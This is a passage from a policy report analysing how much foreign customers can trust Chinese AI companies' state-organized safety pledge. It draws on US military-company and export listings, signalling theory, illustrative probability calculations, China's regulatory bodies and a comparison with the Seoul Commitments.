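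The promise about data is also weak. In the China AI Industry Alliance's English text, signatories promise to limit access to users' data to "authorized use only" but do not specify who may authorize it. A company that gave a customer's files to the Chinese police under a lawful order could argue that it had kept its promise.

### Signatories on the Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), released on 8 June 2026, names eight of the seventeen first signatories or their parent companies. The law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts Alibaba and Baidu among the additions, so the other six were already on the previous list,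 from January 2025. In the table, SASAC is the commission that manages the Chinese state's shares in companies.

| Signatory | On the list | Pentagon's reason in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 360 | By January 2025 | Affiliated with the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security |
| Alibaba | Since June 2026 | Affiliated with the industry ministry and, indirectly, SASAC |
| Baidu | Since June 2026 | Affiliated with the industry ministry and, indirectly, SASAC |
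| China Mobile | By January 2025 | Owned and controlled by SASAC |
| China Telecom's AI subsidiary | By January 2025 (parent) | Parent owned and controlled by SASAC |
| Huawei | By January 2025 | Affiliated with the industry ministry and, indirectly, SASAC |
| SenseTime | By January 2025 | Affiliated with the industry ministry and, indirectly, SASAC |
| Tencent | By January 2025 | Indirectly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army |
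| 01.AI, 4Paradigm, Ant Group, DeepSeek, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, Volcano Engine, Zhipu AI | Not named | None |

This count of eight covers only the Pentagon's list. The Commerce Department keeps a separate one, the Entity List, so the total number of signatories under some American restriction may be higher.

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with listed companies or firms they control. From 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying goods and services that include theirs, with an exception for components. Private customers can still buy from Alibaba, but the US government wants them to reconsider. Moolenaar called the June listings "a warning to American businesses, all levels of government, and the American people", according to *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies,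 a Washington think tank.

### How close does a tie have to be?

Five of the eight entries cite the industry ministry, whose own institute drafted the pledge. Congress made affiliation with the ministry a ground in the law. The version that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) counts companies affiliated with the ministry, including through "research partnerships and projects", as contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

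Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon first listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2024, solely because of its affiliation with the ministry, and argued that it didn't also need to show that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry. It later relisted Hesai on four grounds and did find that the company made such a contribution. The court upheld the listing, but considered only whether it was "reasonable and reasonably explained". Hesai had complained that the Pentagon's approach would let it label almost any commercial company in China a military one.

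Alibaba made a similar objection when it sued the US Defense Department in June 2026. "A regulator is not an affiliate," it wrote in its petition, according to the Associated Press report *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). Alibaba argued that every company operating in China, including American ones, must follow the ministry's rules. In October a judge sided with Alibaba over a related ban on lobbyists (ChinaTechNews, *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026), but did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

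Other courts have reached mixed results. One upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI even though the Pentagon's reasoning was "imperfect in parts", in the words of the law firm White & Case. In August 2026 another issued a preliminary ruling that blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company. The judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). WuXi AppTec never signed the AI pledge, but the ruling shows that a listing can rest on poor evidence.

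The public notice gives foreign customers very little to judge by. Tencent's entire entry is one sentence stating that the company is indirectly affiliated with the army. The notice gives no details of Alibaba's affiliation with the ministry and doesn't mention the safety pledge. But if officials counted joint work on AI safety as a research partnership, a company that helped CAICT test models could strengthen the case for its own listing. American policy would then discourage companies from taking part in the checks that might make their promises believable.

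### The Entity List and the politics of listing

American exporters need a licence to send controlled technology to foreign organizations on the Entity List. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organizations to list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the list.

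In March 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department added 80 organizations in China and elsewhere to its Entity List, as its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). One was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that belongs to CnAISDA. The academy was therefore already under American trade restrictions when CnAISDA's members released the Commitments Framework four months later.

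The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact with the academy, but Elmgren and colleagues point out that the boundaries are unclear on a technical subject like AI, and they expect a "chilling effect". American researchers who avoid the academy will have fewer chances to learn whether its safety work is any good, which could make it harder to test whether the distrust that led to the listing is justified.

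DeepSeek's case shows how much politics affects these lists. Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reported that the interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The administration also delayed listing more than 100 other companies. A senior State Department official had alleged that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*. The Pentagon still does not name DeepSeek, as the table above shows.

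The pause was unusual. The Commerce Department added names to its Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). In February 2026, the Pentagon published an updated version of its own list and immediately deleted it without explanation.

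Commerce resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November 2026 with seven in Southeast Asia, because of a risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted that the rule included no claim that any diversion had occurred. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) described one of the seven as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. None of the seven signed the pledge.

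A foreign customer can infer little from a company's absence from either list, because the US government may distrust a company for a year or more without listing it.

### State shareholders as a liability abroad

Chinese companies seem aware of this distrust. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai for the Asia Society, an American non-profit. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the society, reports that China's central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because they recognize that state ownership can become a liability there.

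Graylin doesn't name these companies or say how many there are, so the observation is useful only as an impression. Other details in the same account fit it. Chinese contacts most often asked for Washington to take companies off its restriction lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their designations. Huawei had come to regard its designation as permanent. DeepSeek, by contrast, has become partly state-owned, according to Graylin.

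Chinese AI companies also have money at stake abroad. Graylin found that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from outside China, partly because text chatbots earn little at home. Alibaba told the court that it was losing backers in the United States and depended on the trust of its partners there.

If a state shareholder puts foreigners off, a state-drafted pledge might too. Seventeen companies signed at the start and five more followed, which suggests they didn't expect this. A pledge is a much looser tie than a shareholding, because it gives the state no votes or board seat. The companies may also have accepted a little suspicion abroad to keep good relations with the ministry at home.

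### From a military tie to a broken promise

If a listing is accurate and a company does supply the Chinese army, an American agency has a serious reason not to buy from it. But a customer can infer little from this about whether the company red-teams its chatbot before release. Beijing has no obvious reason to want a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, and armies want reliable software too.

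The inference is much stronger for promises that Beijing may want a company to break. The earlier formula allowed for a state that wants a promise kept and one that doesn't care. Now let *v* be the chance that the state wants the promise broken, and assume that the company would obey. The credibility of the promise becomes

*wa* + (1 − *w* − *v*)*b*.

The same invented company keeps its promises 90 percent of the time if Beijing wants them kept (*a*) and 30 percent of the time if Beijing doesn't care (*b*). If there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing wants models tested (*w*) and no chance that it wants testing stopped, the credibility of the promise to test stays at 42 percent. For a promise to keep a foreign customer's files private, *w* might also be 20 percent, but there might be a 50 percent chance that Beijing will want to see the files. If the company always hands them over in that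 case, the promise's credibility is 27 percent.

The reason for a listing therefore matters more than the listing itself. The Pentagon says that 360 is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In the fourth commitment, 360 promised to "identify and report security vulnerabilities" in its infrastructure, without specifying to whom. If the Pentagon is right, a foreign customer could reasonably worry that Chinese intelligence would hear about a flaw first. China Mobile's listing raises no such specific worry, because the Pentagon cites only the company's state ownership, which was already well known.

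This supports the mild version of the third reading for some promises. A pledge gives a foreign customer little protection where Beijing may want access to data or control over a model's answers, even if the company signed it sincerely.

The stronger version, that signing should itself lower a customer's trust, is harder to defend. Beijing's power over a company doesn't depend on whether the company signed. DeepSeek was among the first signatories and Moonshot was not, but both are under the same laws. Signing should lower a customer's trust only if it reveals a tie that the customer didn't already know about. The first signatories ranged from state-owned telecoms firms to young start-ups, so a signature reveals little about how close a company is to the state.

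A direct test would compare how well listed and unlisted signatories kept the same promise. If Tencent and Baidu disclosed less about their safety testing than MiniMax and Zhipu, a listing might be a useful warning, though the comparison would have to account for the listed companies mostly being larger and older. American companies have kept their White House commitments unevenly, which shows that firms can fall short without any tie to Beijing.

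Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety testing and make them more likely to cut corners. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but testing does use computing power that a lab could otherwise spend on training.

The risk also depends on how a customer uses the model. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own servers doesn't have to send their files to a Chinese company, which removes most of the worry about data. But the download still includes any censorship trained into the model and any faults the developer failed to find. The American lists give almost no information about how carefully the developer looked for those faults.

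## When a government's involvement tells foreigners anything

The three readings differ over what foreigners can infer from the state's role in the pledge. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in markets and military crises, and they conclude that an act reveals an intention only if someone with a different intention would have been less likely to do it.

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker could make it just as easily without meaning it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, gives private diplomatic assurances as a standard example. Patell and Guest think such talk has some value, because officials who stress the same goals for years reveal something about their priorities. But it is weak evidence when the speaker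 gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. This applies to Chinese AI companies, which want foreign customers whether or not they test their models properly.

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for a party that did not intend to keep its word. A large sacrifice is not enough to show sincerity, because an insincere government will make it too if it expects to gain enough from being believed.

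### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilization. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment and facing punishment only if it breaks it. Fearon called this punishment "audience costs" because it comes from the people who heard the commitment.

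A government can't recover a sunk cost whatever it does next, so the cost can only reveal what the government already wanted. Tied hands also change what the government will want later, because breaking the promise would now hurt it more. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two ideas, signalling and commitment, which earlier scholars had often confused.

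Organizing the AI Safety Commitments involved very little sunk cost. CAICT had to write six points, gather signatures and publish the result, which a government interested only in diplomacy would readily do. Small costs may also fail to impress observers. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which low sunk costs made a sender no more believable than a costless message did, and credibility rose only when the costs were high. The same was true of tied-hands costs, which a sender incurs only by backing down.

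Quek added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover part of them by keeping its word. In the experiments, only reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply all four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They count public commitments to test AI models as tied hands, licensing requirements and investment in testing facilities as sunk costs, and sustained verification of AI systems as an instalment cost. Their examples of reducible costs include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

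By this classification, the Chinese pledge is an attempt to tie hands, and CAICT's plan to verify what companies do would add an instalment cost. The pledge includes nothing like a deposit that a company gets back by keeping its promises, though Quek's results suggest that even a small one might help.

Patell and Guest explain that tying one's hands makes a promise credible only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than what the least trustworthy sender would gain. Otherwise, that sender will make the promise and break it later. In the case they consider, the gain could be dominance over every other country, which almost no penalty could outweigh. A Chinese company that skips a safety test gains a few weeks and some computing power, so a fairly modest penalty could make its pledge credible, as long as companies expected to face it.

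Patell and Guest also warn that intentions can change after the signal, because new people take office or the same people change their minds. Officials may have been sincere about the pledge in December 2024 and then lost interest as competition with American labs intensified. They could also become more interested after a serious accident.

### Would anyone in China punish a broken promise?

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many authoritarian leaders are more vulnerable than scholars had assumed. Many scholars had thought democracies were much better at committing themselves, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. Party elites can also punish a leader if three conditions hold: they can organize without the leader's security services stopping them, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that the leader is at risk. For example, Soviet party officials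 removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their own posts.

Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. If a government's threats are credible, its targets should resist less often. After controlling for military power and other factors, Weeks estimated that targets resisted about 27 percent of threats from democracies and about the same share from one-party states. They resisted 48 percent of threats from "personalist" regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and the security services.

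Later estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) support this. Democracies generally had higher audience costs, but those facing a rival state had about the same audience costs as autocracies with legal procedures for removing the leader, such as China. Voters may give their leaders more leeway against a rival.

So one-party rule doesn't by itself prevent Beijing from making a credible promise. But Weeks's data end in 1999. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and if Xi Jinping's rule has become more personalist, the same theory predicts weaker consequences for breaking promises.

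Ordinary citizens can matter too. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. If people judge safety promises similarly, abandoning "appropriate" measures and "realistic" risk baselines will draw very little disapproval. A promise to publish a named test before every release would be harder to drop.

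This research is only distantly related to safety pledges. The studies concern leaders who publicly threaten other countries, whereas no Politburo member has staked their career on whether MiniMax red-teams its models. Fearon's theory is also mainly about threats, while a safety pledge is meant to reassure. This second difference may matter less, because Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment which found that audience costs can also make assurances credible.

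Domestic punishment seems more likely to come from a scandal. If a signatory's chatbot gave medical advice that killed people, the Chinese public might ask why a state institute had presented the company as committed to safety. Officials who expected to share the blame would have a reason to press for testing beforehand. They would also have a reason to keep the failure quiet afterwards, and the Chinese state has considerable control over the news. State involvement could therefore make a breach less likely but also make foreigners less likely to hear of one.

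Foreign customers are also an audience, and they can punish a company by leaving. But they could do the same to a company that made its promise without Beijing's help.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that governments and companies can send a powerful costly signal by combining their messages and actions. This works best when both the government and the company could have refused. If a company commits independently and a regulator then stakes its reputation on the company's conduct, an observer has two pieces of evidence. CAICT drafted the Chinese pledge, so the state's message and the companies' signatures are closer to one piece of evidence.

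### What the act of organizing reveals

An observer should learn little from an act that both a sincere and an insincere government would probably perform, as a short calculation with invented figures illustrates.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 0.30 chance that Beijing means to enforce the pledge. If it does, it would organize one with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, it would still do so with probability 0.8, because a pledge is cheap and useful in diplomacy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that Beijing means to enforce, now that it has organized the pledge:

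(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The observer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose instead that a Chinese authority publishes a penalty against a signatory for breaking its promise. Say this has a probability of 0.4 if Beijing means to enforce and 0.05 if it doesn't. Starting again from 0.30, the result is

(0.30 × 0.4) / (0.30 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77.

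The penalty is much stronger evidence than the pledge, even though it is less likely under either hypothesis, because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. That ratio is 8 to 1 for the penalty and 9 to 8 for the pledge.

If no penalty appears, the observer should become more doubtful, and the same figures give about 0.21. This change is smaller than the one a penalty would cause, because even a serious government might find no breach to punish.

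The disagreement between the favourable and diplomatic readings is over the 0.8. Someone who thinks Beijing rarely attaches its institutes to promises it doesn't care about might use 0.3 instead, and the pledge alone would then raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.56. Singer's argument that industry initiatives in China usually stay close to government wishes supports a lower figure. The best way to estimate the figure is to look at how often earlier state-organized pledges led to enforcement.

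### When state organization helps and when it hurts

Even an observer who knew exactly how likely Beijing was to be serious would still have to ask whether the promise would have been better without the state. With *q* for the chance that the state wants the promise kept, *e* for the chance that a company complies under state pressure, and *f* for the chance that it complies if it signed because officials asked and they then left it alone, the earlier formula becomes

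*qe* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The baseline is *f*₀, the chance that a company complies with a pledge it made without the state. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *e* is 0.8, *f* is 0.1 and *f*₀ is 0.3. If *q* is 0.3, the chance of compliance is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, so state organization makes practically no difference. If *q* is 0.6, the chance is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52, a large improvement.

State organization helps when

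*q* > (*f*₀ − *f*) / (*e* − *f*),

which is about 0.29 with these figures. Below that, the state's involvement makes the promise less credible, even if nobody in Beijing wants the company to break it. The table combines the two examples by treating a government that means to enforce the pledge as one that wants it kept.

| What the observer has seen | *q* | Chance of compliance (0.30 without the state) |
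| --- | --- | --- |
| No published penalty | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Nothing beyond the starting estimate | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| The state organizes a pledge | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A published penalty | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Harm is possible only if *f* is lower than *f*₀, and there are good reasons to expect that it is. A company that volunteers a safety promise probably cares about safety or has customers who do. A company that signs at the request of a ministry's institute may care only about staying on good terms with the ministry, which it achieves by signing.

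*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found some support for this among American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to carry out their commitments to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which suggests a high *e*. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits a lower *f* for companies that sign under pressure. However, an invitation from CAICT is much gentler than a threat, and the facilities were all subject to a binding law.

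Marquis and Qian (2014) make a similar distinction for Chinese companies in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*. In their model, dependence on the government helps explain why companies publish reports on social responsibility, while the risk that officials will monitor them affects how much substance the reports have. By the same reasoning, a company that depends on the government but faces little monitoring can have a strong reason to sign a safety pledge without having much reason to carry it out.

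Comparing state-organized pledges with voluntary ones also raises a selection problem. Most of the signatories had never made such a pledge before, so without the state they might have made none. In that case, a foreign customer of Huawei should compare the pledge with what Huawei would have done without it, which could be better or worse than what a company that volunteers a pledge does.

### Acts that would separate the readings

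*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to stand for. A signature is very easy to fake in this sense, since a company can sign without testing anything. The following acts would be harder to fake or more awkward for a government that cared only about appearances:

1. A Chinese authority penalizes a signatory and names the promise it broke. This would embarrass a company that Beijing wants to promote abroad. A penalty under ordinary app or data rules wouldn't count for nearly as much, because Beijing's willingness to enforce its laws is not in dispute.
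2. The AIIA suspends a signatory or refuses an applicant. This costs less than a fine, but the alliance would have to give up a name that makes its list look impressive.
3. CAICT or an independent evaluator regularly publishes test results that name the companies and include failures. A list of companies that passed would be weak evidence, because an evaluator protecting its members could produce one.
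4. A regulator makes one of the promises compulsory and cites the pledge as the source. It could, for instance, make compliance a condition of the generative AI registration that an article in Lawfare describes as a "survival condition" for companies. A government interested only in foreign opinion would have little reason to impose this burden.
5. A signatory delays or withdraws a profitable model because it failed a safety test, and publishes the result. This is better evidence about the company than about Beijing, since a company might do it without any pressure.
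6. A signatory refuses a state demand for a foreign customer's data, or openly reports it, and remains in business. This would count against the fear that companies must obey Beijing whenever it wants a promise broken. A documented order to break one of the six promises would strongly support that fear.

The first four acts mainly help distinguish the favourable reading from the diplomatic one. They do much less to rule out the third reading, because a state that punishes poor testing may still demand access to private files.

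More signatures, a longer text, an English translation or a launch at an international conference would not help foreigners tell whether a government meant to enforce the pledge or wanted only the diplomatic benefits. Either kind of government would want all of these, and a company that wanted good relations with the government would sign in either case.

Company disclosures fall somewhere in between. A statement that a company "conducts red-team testing" is easy to write. If the company names the model, the test, the date and the score, outsiders can try to reproduce the result, and the company risks its reputation if they can't. Even good signals can lose their value when perverse incentives change their meaning, a problem raised in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. For example, if Chinese public buyers awarded tender points for a safety certificate, companies would have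 a reason to train for the certificate's test rather than make their models safer.

Observers would learn the most after an undisputed breach, such as a signatory releasing a major model and admitting that it was untested. In an ordinary year, an observer can't tell whether a lack of penalties means that companies are complying, that breaches are staying hidden or that officials don't care. If officials stay silent after a public breach, only indifference could easily explain it, and the observer should lower *q* by much more than the drop from 0.30 to 0.21 in the example.

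## Which state bodies are behind the pledges, and what they mean by safety

Several Chinese state bodies share authority over AI and compete for more of it, although the calculations above treated the state as one actor that either wants a promise kept or doesn't. CAICT, which drafted the AI Safety Commitments, has less authority than most of these bodies. A foreign customer therefore needs to know which body wants a promise kept and whether that body could do anything about a breach.

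### Who can bind a company

| Body | Part in the pledges | Power over AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAICT | Drafts them and runs the AIIA | Tests models and helps write standards, but cannot issue binding rules |
| Industry ministry | Supervises CAICT | Issues binding rules with other ministries; can suspend apps |
| CAC | None visible in 2024; a deputy head spoke at the forum that launched the 2026 convention on agents | Writes the main binding rules on generative AI services and runs the mandatory filing |
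| National Development and Reform Commission | One of its officials confirmed government support for CnAISDA | Leads economic planning |
| Foreign ministry | Published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which CnAISDA promotes | None over companies at home |

The CAC has the most direct power. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes it as marginal to AI policy in 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology led it. The CAC's rise began around 2020. By then, recommendation algorithms on apps like Douyin and Taobao were choosing what hundreds of millions of people read and bought, and the party worried about losing control of that information. The CAC responded with binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. It also created a compulsory register of algorithms, which it later adapted for chatbots.

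Even binding rules can be mild or vague. The CAC's first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was softer. Singer and Sheehan also found parts of the earlier rules too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". If a regulator wrote the pledge's "appropriate" measures into law without defining them, they would also be too vague to enforce.

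The industry ministry can also bind companies, though usually jointly with other state bodies. On 2 April 2026, it issued trial measures on AI ethics reviews with the Ministry of Science and Technology and eight other departments. The science ministry coordinates the reviews, while the industry ministry and other authorities carry them out and supervise them, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*. An earlier draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies to set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. The committee had to confirm that the company's technology did not endanger human lives or undermine the party-led social order.

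Companies must now submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, and outside experts must review high-risk systems, such as highly autonomous decision-making systems (Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). High-risk projects also include systems that merge humans with machines and significantly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health (Zhu 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). These measures overlap with the first of the six commitments, but their enforcement depends partly on a filing system that the CAC created.

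CAICT can only recommend and persuade, but it has growing influence over the standards that regulators use. In March 2026 TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, set up a working group on AI safety. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of the group's four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. The chair, Zhou Bowen, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

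The planning commission supports CnAISDA, but that support is hard to turn into pressure on a company because the commission doesn't control the chatbot filing. The foreign ministry can describe Chinese rules to foreigners but can't apply them to Tencent. The ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Such a law could settle which body is in charge of AI safety.

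Until then, bodies with overlapping duties tend to act in parallel. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued the first warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted a guide to using the software safely. The AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests. It had also led a separate set of safety commitments for agents, which 13 companies signed in early February, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

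In that case at least, the alliance did practical work alongside the regulators. But the CAC's low profile in the pledges weakens the favourable reading. If Beijing as a whole stood behind the AI Safety Commitments, one would expect the regulator with the strongest hold on chatbots to have publicly endorsed them. Rivalry between agencies could also explain its absence. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reports that several parts of the Chinese state were competing for leadership on AI governance. If so, foreigners may learn more from the pledge about the industry ministry's ambitions than about Beijing's intentions.

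### Has Xi Jinping taken up the cause?

A clear instruction from China's top leaders would make the rivalry matter less. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a keynote that called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the English summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He also asked countries to take seriously both "inherent and secondary risks", roughly those that arise within AI systems and those that follow from their use.

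Sheehan traces the line about human control to ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in 2021, and Xi used it in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of five specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, identifies Xi's explicit reference to "loss of control" (失控) as newer. He had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general, but Arcesati knows of no earlier time when he applied it specifically to AI.

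The foreign ministry's English summary does not include the phrase "loss of control". If Xi had chosen it to impress foreign safety experts, his diplomats would probably have translated it. But summaries leave out a lot, so the omission is only weak evidence against the diplomatic reading.

The specialists disagree about what will follow. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects tighter regulation, most likely more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". In the past, Chinese leaders usually left safety to the end of their remarks, and officials thought the dangers of large models were distant while Chinese models lagged behind. Lu also suggests a diplomatic motive, since China needs to address shared international concerns if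 it wants to lead. She leaves open whether action will follow and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

Arcesati is more doubtful that China's leaders share the concerns of foreign safety researchers. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Western debates focus more on a superintelligent system that nobody can stop.

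The speech gives foreigners some reason to raise their estimate of *w*, the chance that Beijing wants companies to test for dangerous behaviour, but less reason to trust the pledges. Xi listed laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response as methods, and the official summary does not include industry self-discipline. Beijing could therefore do everything on that list and still let the AI Safety Commitments lapse.

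The industry ministry, which had the best opportunity to connect the speech with the pledges, released an action plan on AI ethics the same day. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a document for governments. The plan calls for countries to manage risks in tiers and review ethics throughout a system's life, and the ministry will work with international organizations and developing countries. Companies appear mainly as "stakeholders" whom the ministry will encourage to clarify their responsibilities. The CAC and the planning commission released their own international initiatives around the same conference, and DigiChina's contributors discussed those instead of the ministry's plan. All three bodies produced documents for foreign governments, which fits the diplomatic reading better than the favourable one.

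### One word for safety and security

Even firm backing from Beijing helps a foreign customer only if Beijing means the same thing by safety as the customer does. The pledge's title uses the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". Safety usually concerns accidents and unforeseen faults, while security concerns deliberate attacks. Sheehan explains that in Chinese policy, *anquan* can cover an AI system that escapes human control, a hacker who breaks into a model, or a chatbot that discusses a forbidden political subject.

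The same Chinese term can be translated as "safety" or "security". China's national standard for generative AI uses "security" in its own English title, but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they thought most of the text was about preventing accidents. The English text of the AI Safety Commitments often uses both words together.

The meaning of *anquan* depends partly on which body uses the word. Sheehan writes that the CAC required *anquan* evaluations in its early rules on algorithms to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. The party leadership's July 2024 call for AI oversight appeared in a passage on disaster prevention, after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan is confident that this call was not about chatbot output, because the leadership dealt with generated content elsewhere in the document. A follow-up article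 in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

A Chinese company and a foreign customer can therefore agree that a model should undergo *anquan* testing and have different tests in mind.

### How the pledge compares with the Seoul Commitments

The pledge's wording gives some indication of what its drafters meant by safety, especially when read beside the international version that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The table compares the China AI Industry Alliance's English text with the text the UK government published.

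| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | The company defines "realistic" risk baselines | The company sets thresholds for intolerable risk, explains them and gives examples |
| If a model is too risky | The company outlines how it reduces risks | The company does not develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| Testing | Experts red-team models before release or update, with emphasis on reasoning and on fields such as healthcare and law | The company assesses risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; insiders and outsiders red-team for severe threats |
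| Open models | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source work | No separate promise |
| Transparency | The company discloses its safety measures and its models' abilities, limits and risks | The company also publishes a safety framework by a set date and explains how outsiders help check that it follows it |

The two texts differ most in what they commit a company to do after a bad test result. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If it had signed the Seoul text, it should already have set the level at which this risk becomes intolerable, and releasing the model above that level would break its pledge. Under the Chinese text, it could record the risk, take some measures against it and release the model without clearly breaking any promise.

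The Chinese pledge is broader in other respects. The Seoul text applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, while the Chinese one also covers ordinary models and applies to every update as well as every release. It has much more on poisoned training data, users' files and server security. A hospital that buys an ordinary Chinese model to sort patient records might find these promises more useful than a threshold for catastrophic risk.

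It also mentions open-source work, which the Seoul text does not. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and the safeguards on the developer's own servers don't come with it. But the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above the threshold presumably also covers publishing its weights.

The Seoul Commitments also have loopholes. Companies choose their own thresholds and may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk. They should take advice on those thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and share with those parties what they cannot publish. Zhipu's home government is the Chinese government, so a foreigner who distrusts the Chinese state can't avoid it entirely by asking Chinese companies to sign the commitments.

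### What the mandatory tests cover

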